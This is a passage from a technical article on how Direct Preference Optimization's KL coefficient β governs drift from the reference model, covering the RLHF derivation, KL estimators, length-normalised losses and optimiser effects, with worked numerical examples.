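# How sensitive Direct Preference Optimization is to its KL coefficient, and how it compares with online reinforcement learning

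## Preference training, reference models and KL divergence

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure developers used at the time to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The two methods share an objective, in which the KL coefficient β controls how strongly the trained model is held near its starting point.

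### From demonstrations to preferences

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*), so its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect good responses to sample prompts and train the model to make those responses more likely, using the next-token loss for language modelling given in the online RLHF Book's chapter *Definitions & Background*. They then keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and measure later changes against it. When the model that generated a preference dataset is not publicly available, Rafailov and colleagues build a substitute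 reference by fine-tuning on the better response in each pair.

SFT needs someone to write a good answer, but it is often easier to judge which of two answers is better. A preference pair records such a judgement as two responses to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected. People made these judgements in early work, but Nathan Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, another chapter of the same textbook, that a strong language model now does the rating in most popular datasets. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the developers took the chosen responses from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) and the rejected ones from a very small model in the same family (Qwen 3 0.6B).

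A pair gives an order and no quantities. The usual bridge from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden reward r and that only the difference in reward matters:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If response A has a reward of 2 and response B has a reward of 1, judges should pick A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so preference data can only be used to estimate reward differences between responses to the same prompt, not absolute rewards. When a dataset holds just one verdict on each pair, the preferred response wins 100% of the recorded comparisons, a rate that no finite gap can produce.

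In classic RLHF, the developer next trains a reward model, a separate network that scores responses. It typically starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the pairs. The trained reward model will score any response, including kinds that no judge saw.

### Reward minus β times divergence

That is why RLHF does not simply maximise the score. Its objective is

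$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts x, where π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The left-hand term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The right-hand term is a charge for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two grounds for the charge: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, so a model that wanders off can raise its score while its true quality falls (over-optimisation), and a model without the charge may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

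β works as an exchange rate. At β = 0.1, ten units of divergence cost as much as one point of reward; at β = 0.01 the same ten units cost a tenth of a point. In theory, then, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

### KL divergence and its two scales

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

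To estimate the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference model, one draws many responses from the trained model, subtracts each response's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the trained model, and averages the differences. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural. Lambert, in *Q&A 2*, describes the divergence as the additional message length that results from encoding samples of one distribution with a code built for another. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

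KL divergence is also asymmetric. Suppose a trained model never gives half of the responses (by probability) that the reference model would give, and keeps the rest in their old proportions. Measured with samples from the trained model, its divergence from the reference is only log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Measured with samples from the reference model, the divergence is infinite. RLHF uses the first direction, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls the reverse KL. He contrasts it with SFT, whose loss amounts to minimising the forward KL from a dataset to the model. A low reverse KL therefore shows that the model seldom writes responses that are very unlikely under the reference, but it is weak evidence that the model has kept the reference's variety.

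Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so practitioners estimate the divergence from samples. The plain estimate averages the log-ratio above over generated responses. It is right on average but noisy, and a single response can give a negative value even though the true divergence is never negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, called this estimate k1 and compared it with two alternatives, writing r for the reference probability divided by the trained model's probability. He tested them on pairs of normal distributions with a known divergence, and the bias and spread below are fractions of that true value.

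| Estimator | Formula | Bias, spread at true KL of 0.005 | Bias, spread at true KL of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0, 20 | 0, 2 |
| k2 | ½(log r)² | 0.002, 1.42 | 0.25, 1.73 |
| k3 | (r − 1) − log r | 0, 1.42 | 0, 1.7 |

Many training libraries adopted k3, which looks like the obvious choice on these numbers, but it can be less reliable with language models. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) used DPO to train a small model, GPT-2, to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave a divergence of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 varies so much because r becomes enormous for rare responses that are far more likely under the reference model than under the trained model. PyTorch's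 library function applies k3 token by token, where ratios should stay nearer to 1, so the result mainly concerns whole-response ratios. Amini and colleagues propose computing the exact divergence over the full vocabulary at each position of a sampled response and adding up the positions. This estimate can never be negative, and it reduced the standard deviation to 0.11.

According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is valid only on tokens that the model itself generated. On any other text, it estimates neither direction of the KL divergence. DPO training logs show log-ratios on the responses in the dataset, which usually came from another model or an earlier state of this one, so those log-ratios do not measure drift. Measuring drift requires generating new responses from the trained model.

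Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so the divergence for a whole response is a sum of per-token contributions. Some researchers report this sum, while others report the average per token. The 6.76 nats above are per response, but *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), which sweeps β on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, reports nats per token. A per-token average of 0.05 nats is 5 nats over a 100-token answer and 100 nats over a 2,000-token chain of reasoning. A reader who compares one paper's sum with another's average can easily misjudge which of two runs diverged more. Even within a single run, the average may fall while the sum rises if the model learns to write longer answers.

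The effect of β also depends on whether the penalty is summed or averaged over tokens. In DPO, β multiplies the log-ratio of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. If an online method instead averages its penalty over the tokens, the penalty is divided by the response's length, so a β of 0.1 constrains the model much less than it would if applied to the sum. Unless labeled otherwise, "drift" means the whole-response divergence in nats.

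### Methods that sample: PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the standard way to optimize the RLHF objective when DPO appeared. At each step, the current model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the trainer subtracts β times the log-ratio between the current and reference models' probabilities. Another network, the critic, predicts the expected reward, and the advantage is the reward minus this prediction. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. PPO can reuse a batch of responses for several updates. To limit how far these updates move the model, it takes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1. Because clipping only limits movement from the model that produced the latest batch, the model can still drift far from the reference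 model over many batches, and the β penalty limits that drift.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic and samples a group of responses to each prompt. In *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) and *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), the advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out. The name covers several variants. *RePO*'s formula averages over the tokens of each response. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025)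 leave out that averaging because it can bias training, and they subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

### DPO as classification

DPO needs neither a reward model nor any sampling. Rafailov and colleagues solved the RLHF objective for its best model, rewrote the reward in terms of that model, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a classification loss on a fixed set of pairs:

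$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The term in square brackets is the margin, which measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. A response's implicit reward is β times its log-ratio, and it replaces the reward model's score. At the start of training, the trained and reference models are identical, so the margin is zero and the implied chance that the chosen response wins is 50%. Raising that chance to 73% takes a margin of 10 nats at β = 0.1 and 100 nats at β = 0.01. The loss takes only a few lines of code, and Lambert notes that storing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance cuts peak memory by about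 half.

### Data and loss are separate choices

Comparisons of DPO with PPO usually change both the source of the responses and the form of the loss. Offline training uses responses collected beforehand. In online training, the current model generates responses during the run, and a reward model, a checker or another language model scores them. A contrastive loss such as DPO's widens the gap between the log-probabilities of two responses, while a policy-gradient loss such as PPO's weights each response's log-probability by its advantage.

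*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies common methods by whether they push down the probability of bad responses. It finds that PPO does this, as contrastive losses such as DPO's do, because a response with below-average reward enters the PPO update with a negative sign. In this classification, DPO and PPO differ in how they sample responses.

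Online DPO shows that the source of the data and the loss can be chosen independently. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which the current model writes two responses to a prompt, a larger language model picks the better one, and the trainer applies the ordinary DPO loss to the pair. The model's parameters affect both which responses it writes and the loss on them, but Guo and colleagues treat the responses as fixed when they compute the gradient.

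| | Responses collected beforehand | Responses from the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | DPO | Online DPO |
| Policy-gradient loss | Uncommon; PPO tolerates only slightly stale samples | PPO, GRPO |

Lanchantin and colleagues use the DPO loss throughout and vary how often they refresh the model that generates responses. Training is fully online when they refresh it every step (s = 1) and offline when they never refresh it. They also tested refreshing every 5, 10 and 100 steps, which they call semi-online. A difference between the online and offline results cannot come from the form of the loss, as it could in a comparison of DPO with PPO.

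Online training does not require new human judgements, and in most runs the scores come from a reward model trained on old preference pairs. Guo and colleagues point out that such a model has to score responses unlike those it was trained on, so part of the mismatch remains.

### Win rate

Most comparisons of these methods report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent and the judge. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the opponent is the reference model and the judge is the same reward model that labelled the training pairs. This makes the experiment well controlled, but the results are weaker evidence of what people would prefer. Guo and colleagues used one language model to label training pairs and a different one to judge, which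 reduced the risk of rewarding a model for exploiting one judge's quirks. They also averaged over both orders of presentation, because model judges can favour a response for its position. Lanchantin and colleagues scored the same models with two judges and found that GPT-4o gave lower win rates overall than an older GPT-4, although the two largely agreed on the ranking. Model judges also have a known tendency to favour longer answers.

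How ties are counted can change a win rate as much as the choice of judge does. When human raters compared Guo and colleagues' online and offline DPO models on a helpfulness task, online DPO won 58.6% of comparisons, tied 21.2% and lost 20.2%. Its win rate is 59% if ties count as losses, 69% if they count as half a win, and 74% if they are excluded.

### What a practitioner has to decide

DPO users must choose β before training. After preliminary experiments, Guo and colleagues chose 0.1 for DPO, and 1.0 and 0.002 for two related losses whose coefficients are also called β, so a value that suits one method may not suit another. Lambert considers β easier to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning, but adds that the best value depends on the model and the data.

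The practitioner must also decide whether a fixed dataset is enough or whether fresh samples are worth the work of generating and scoring them throughout the run. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, thinks DPO on fixed data produces a solid model but not the best one, because the dataset's coverage limits what the model can learn. This decision interacts with the choice of β, which restrains the model's movement away from the reference. The further the model moves, the less information a fixed dataset provides about the responses it now gives.

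## What the KL coefficient sets in theory

β sets the trade-off between reward and drift, and this trade-off also determines the ideal model. In that model, each extra point of reward raises a response's log-probability by 1/β nats relative to other responses to the same prompt. The derivation of this rule also shows what must be true for β to control drift.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

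Take a single prompt x and a fixed reward function r. Both terms of the RLHF objective are averages over the model's own responses, so they combine into one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Rafailov and colleagues solve this in a few lines, and Lambert writes out every step of the algebra. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Next, define a new distribution:

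$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising constant Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on π. The first term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best model under this objective. Its probabilities are the reference model's, each multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

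For a language model this formula is useless as it stands, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 responses of 100 tokens alone. DPO gets around the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

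The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r)=\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The last step is to replace the unknown π\* with the model being trained and find the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. This means minimising the DPO loss, −log σ(βm), where m is the margin.

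Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution does not restrict which preferences the method can represent. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone produce the same preferences and the same optimal model. Each set of reward functions related in this way contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref), provided β is positive and the reference model gives every response some probability. Fitting a reward function of this form to the data therefore also gives its optimal model.

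β has a different job in the loss than in the objective. In the loss, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, β is an inverse temperature that converts log-ratio margins into preference logits (log-odds). The same textbook explains why the reference probabilities have to stay in the loss: without them, the loss could credit a response for being likely already, when training had done nothing to make it more so.

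### Reward and drift with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it favours the worst response, and its expected reward is 0.70. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing each of these by their sum, 2.79, gives the optimal model's probabilities. The same calculation gives the other rows.

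| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Drift (nats) | Reward per extra nat since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 0.43, 0.31, 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.013 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.34 |

Reward rises by about ten points per nat over the first hundredth of a nat of KL divergence from the reference model. Between the optima for β = 0.5 and β = 0.1, it rises by a third of a point per nat. At each optimum the marginal gain is exactly β points per nat, because the ideal model moves away from the reference until further divergence would add less reward than the KL penalty subtracts.

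Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, point out that maximising reward with a KL penalty is equivalent to maximising it under a cap on KL. Varying β therefore traces the whole reward-drift frontier, which is the best reward available at each level of drift. They also show that the reward gained at the optimum is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the example, the two divergences at β = 1 are 0.323 and 0.327, which sum to the gain of 0.65. At β = 0.1 they are 1.61 and 11.39, and the second is large because A and B have almost no probability left.

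Diminishing returns also occur beyond this example. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that the gain can grow no faster than the square root of the drift, as long as extreme rewards are about as rare under the reference model as in a normal distribution. When the rewards are exactly normal with standard deviation s, the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives a gain of s²/β and a drift of s²/(2β²), so halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the drift. Training may not reach these maximum gains. On a safety task and a summarisation task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well below the frontier. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one, came close to it.

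Drift in the example levels off at log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, because the model can drift no further once it always answers C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this end state preference collapse and notes that it ignores minority preferences. The limit is much higher for real responses. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, always producing that answer means a drift of 69 nats.

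The β = 5 row has a different problem. C has the highest reward, yet the optimal model still gives A more probability. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the general rule as

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, a large β preserves that preference. In the example, C becomes more likely than A only when β falls below 2.2. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the optimal model ranks every pair as people do. That seems too strong, because Z(x) cancels without this condition. At β = 5 the margin between C and A is 0.4 nats, and 5 × 0.4 gives the correct reward gap of 2. They are right, though, that a model can fit the preferences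 perfectly and still be more likely to write the rejected response. This is common with long responses. If the chosen response starts 50 nats less likely than the rejected one, perhaps only because it is longer, and wins 75% of comparisons, β has to be below 0.022 for the optimal model to be more likely to write the chosen response.

Lowering β amplifies the effect of errors in the rewards, because the formula divides each error by β and then exponentiates it. Overrating a response by half a point multiplies its odds by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the shortfall from optimising an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β.

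### The margin implied by one pair

For a single preference pair, if judges choose one response 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the loss is smallest when the margin equals log 3 (about 1.10) divided by β.

| β | Fitted margin (nats) | Growth in the odds of chosen over rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 3-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 9-fold |
| 0.1 | 11 | 59,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 110 | 5 × 10^47-fold |

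The judges have the same mild preference in every row, but the model has to shift its probabilities by a different amount to express it. A shift of 110 nats is possible for long texts because it adds up over many tokens. Across two responses of 500 tokens each, it averages about 0.1 nats per token.

The margin compares only two responses, so a margin of 110 nats does not imply a drift of 110 nats. In the three-response example at β = 0.1, the margin between C and A is 20 nats, but the drift is 1.61 nats. A model could also reach a large margin by making an already improbable rejected response even less likely, which would barely change its usual output.

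These calculations also show that a larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model, though the literature is inconsistent on this. *SP^2DPO* (2026) instead associates larger values with stronger updates and smaller values with tighter anchoring to the reference model. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) also says a larger β lets the model explore a larger space. The confusion is understandable because β also multiplies the gradient, so a larger value can make the policy move faster in an actual training run.

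### What the derivation assumes

The Bradley-Terry assumption fails when judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it gives every response a single hidden reward. The proof by Rafailov and colleagues also needs the reference model to give every response a positive probability. Language models nearly always meet this condition because they give every token some probability, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* warns that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated wherever the reference probability is small.

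The preference data also need good coverage, because β may not limit the model's drift at all if some responses are missing from the comparisons. In the three-response example with β = 1, suppose that the dataset compares only B with C. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever C is 1.81 times as likely as B. The ideal model meets that condition, but so does a model that answers A 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% between B and C in that ratio. This second model has an expected reward of 0.02, far below the reference model's 0.70, and its drift is 0.64 nats. The RLHF objective would penalise that drift because it averages over the model's own responses, but the DPO loss does not, because A appears in no pair. The DPO loss is the same for both models, so the result of training depends on the starting point, the optimiser and how the network generalises.

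The theory also assumes that the network can represent π\*. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when it cannot, DPO finds the closest reward function the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. The paper's counterexample has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, a reference model that gives each a probability of one third, and a model with a single adjustable parameter. Raising that parameter makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the parameter to fit them, and the second response, which is the best, loses probability. With β = 5 and nearly all the data on that comparison, the probabilities become about 40%, 27% and 33%, and the expected reward falls from 2.00 to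 1.94. This happens even with unlimited, correctly labelled data and a reference model that covers every response equally.

A model with one parameter is an extreme case, and the two theoretical papers differ on how well it represents large networks. Yang and colleagues expect the error to be small in overparameterised models. Gopalan and colleagues regard the error as typical, because even a large model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. They also report that a loss corrected for the error does better than DPO on held-out human preferences, which is indirect evidence that the error matters in practice.

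Finally, the derivation assumes true preference rates and exact optimisation. Yang and colleagues put the sampling error at the order of 1/√N for N pairs, but this gives limited reassurance because most datasets record only one verdict per pair. With only one verdict, a sufficiently flexible model can always lower the loss by widening the margin, whatever the value of β. Yang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Fisch and colleagues, which found that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity, often leaving even the chosen responses with almost no probability.

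β alone does not determine how far DPO moves a model from its reference. Lambert gives a common description of DPO in calling its KL distance static, on the grounds that training steps directly towards the solution defined by β. But if that solution lies at infinity, the drift depends on when training stops. If the solution is finite, β sets the penalty per nat of drift, and the amount of drift also depends on the rewards. If the rewards in the example were 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the drift at β = 1 would be about 0.003 nats instead of 0.32.

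### Reward scale and label noise

The optimal model depends on the reward r and the coefficient β only through the ratio r/β, so multiplying every reward and β by ten leaves it unchanged. A reported β of 0.05 for a PPO run is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the spread of the reward model's scores.

DPO has no separate reward model, and it may seem to escape this problem. Bradley-Terry does fix a unit: one point of reward is one unit of log-odds in the judges' verdicts. But the log-odds depend on how consistent the judges are as well as on how much the responses differ in quality. Kruzhilov makes this explicit in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* by writing

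$$\beta=\frac{\lambda}{s_a}$$

where λ is the KL weight in the RLHF objective and s_a is the scale of the annotators' noise. The usual formulation sets s_a to 1.

Suppose two responses differ in quality by one point and λ is 0.1, so the ideal margin is 10 nats. Noisy judges with s_a = 2 pick the better response 62% of the time, judges with s_a = 1 pick it 73% of the time, and consistent judges with s_a = 0.5 pick it 88% of the time. To reach 10 nats, DPO needs a β of 0.05 with the noisy judges, 0.1 with the middle group and 0.2 with the consistent ones. If a developer keeps β at 0.1 and replaces the noisiest judges with the most consistent ones, the fitted margin rises from 5 nats to 20, even though the responses have not changed. Switching from a mixed pool of human raters to a single language model is a change of this kind.

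A developer cannot separate λ from s_a using preference data alone, because the likelihood contains only their ratio. A sweep over β can show which ratio works best on a dataset, but not whether a high value worked best because the labels were clean or because the model needed to stay close to its reference.

### Length-normalised losses

Some developers change the units of β by dividing each response's log-ratio by its length in tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the loss as

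$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Here β multiplies an average per token instead of a sum. If both responses have the same length, the loss is identical to standard DPO with a coefficient of β/|y|. The table applies this to β = 5, the value in the Olmo 3 recipe.

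| Length of both responses (tokens) | Equivalent β in standard DPO | Fitted margin for a 75% preference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 110 |
| 2,000 | 0.0025 | 439 |

A β of 5 is thus as strict as the common 0.1 for 50-token responses and ten times looser for 500-token responses, even though it is fifty times larger.

Both conventions have been used to train the same model. *Tulu 3* (2024) used the length-normalised loss with β = 5, while *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model using standard DPO with β = 0.1. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses both losses in one set of experiments. Its standard setting sums log-probabilities, but it uses length normalisation with β = 5 for an OLMo 2 model.

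When the two responses differ in length, no single β in standard DPO is equivalent to a length-normalized β. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, dividing β = 5 by length gives coefficients of 0.0125 and 0.05. Lowering the rejected response's log-probability by one nat then reduces the loss as much as raising the chosen response's by four. The link to the RLHF objective also weakens. If we read the loss as Bradley-Terry applied to reward per token, the two β log Z(x) terms are divided by different lengths and no longer cancel.

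SimPO, a related method, changes the units of β again because it averages log-probabilities over tokens and drops the reference model. Its β therefore multiplies the model's average log-probability instead of a log-ratio. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* ran its other DPO variants at β = 0.1 but had to use 2.5 for SimPO, because SimPO's performance collapsed when the model was trained for three epochs at 0.1. To compare two published values of β, a reader needs to know whether each loss sums or averages over tokens, whether it includes a reference model, and how long the responses are.

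## Why the drift in a real run differs from the theory

Two DPO runs with the same β, loss and data can end at very different distances from the reference model. The derivation describes a model at the minimum of the loss, but real runs stop before reaching it, and on many datasets the minimum lies at an infinite margin. The loss also depends only on the responses in the pairs, so reaching its minimum would not guarantee a small drift.

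### β also scales each training step

Training lowers the loss in small steps, and the slope of the loss affects how large they are. Write m for the margin. The DPO loss on one pair is log(1 + e^(−βm)), and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m}=-\beta\,\frac{e^{-\beta m}}{1+e^{-\beta m}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The sigmoid is the probability of the wrong verdict under the model's implicit rewards. It starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows. The β in front comes from the chain rule. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each parameter by the gradient times a learning rate η, so cutting β tenfold makes the first steps ten times smaller. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov found that the average gradient at the start of training was proportional to β to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

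To predict where a run ends, Kruzhilov assumes that a pair stops moving once its slope falls below a tolerance τ. The tolerance stands in for gradient noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βm) equal to τ and solving for m gives

$$m=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right),\qquad \beta>2\tau$$

The slope is steepest at the first step, where it equals β/2. If β is below 2τ, even that slope is under the tolerance, so the model barely leaves the reference. Kruzhilov calls this region the dead zone. As β increases past 2τ, the margin rises to a peak near β = 4.6τ and then declines roughly as log(β/τ)/β. In this model τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate halves the β at which the margin peaks.

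The main test is a sweep on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences, with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Kruzhilov used SGD with the same learning rate throughout and estimated τ at about 0.0006. The table compares the rule's predictions at that value of τ with his measurements.

| β | Margin from the rule (nats) | Measured mean margin (nats) | Measured drift (nats per token) |
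|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 (dead zone) | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 (dead zone) | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 51 | not run | not run |
| 0.2 | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

As β grows, drift rises and then falls, whereas in theory it should only fall. A developer who lowers β from 0.002 to 0.001 to let this model move further from its reference model instead cuts the drift by more than half. Different coefficients can also produce almost the same drift, as with β = 0.002 and a run at β = 0.005 that reached 0.84 nats per token.

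The rule correctly predicts the shape of the drift curve but not its height. It gives a ceiling for a single pair, and the measured means are mostly about a third of that ceiling because margins vary widely between pairs. At β = 0.0025, the median margin was 87 nats, while the top 5% of pairs exceeded 700. There was also drift in the dead zone, where the rule predicts none. At β = 0.001, it was 0.35 nats per token, or 175 nats over a 500-token answer. Kruzhilov's main estimate of τ comes from the position of the peak in this same sweep, so the agreement on where the peak lies is not an independent test of the rule.

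### Why AdamW hides most of this

Few people train language models with plain SGD. The usual optimiser, AdamW, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. β multiplies both, so it cancels, apart from a small constant ε that the optimiser adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If h is the gradient without its factor of β, the step is proportional to

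$$\frac{\text{average of } h}{\text{typical size of } h+\varepsilon/\beta}$$

The ε/β term dominates and shrinks the step only when β is tiny. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, Kruzhilov estimates that the step at the start of training falls to half its size when β is about 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and about 7 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B. His AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by a language model, are consistent with these estimates. The model clearly learned at β = 10⁻³, but at β = 10⁻⁶ and below, the loss stayed near its starting value and the drift stayed near zero.

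β is commonly set between 0.01 and 0.2, and even the low end of that range is about 900 times the higher of those thresholds. A length-normalised β of 5 on 2,000-token responses is equivalent to 0.0025 in standard DPO, which is still more than 200 times that threshold. Very few practitioners should therefore need to worry about the dead zone, and Kruzhilov expects that AdamW at ordinary coefficients will largely restore the theoretical pattern, in which a smaller β gives a larger margin. Gradient clipping or a larger ε would raise the thresholds. All of his runs trained small added matrices (LoRA) on models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the thresholds for full training of large models are unknown.

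### Equal losses can hide unequal drift

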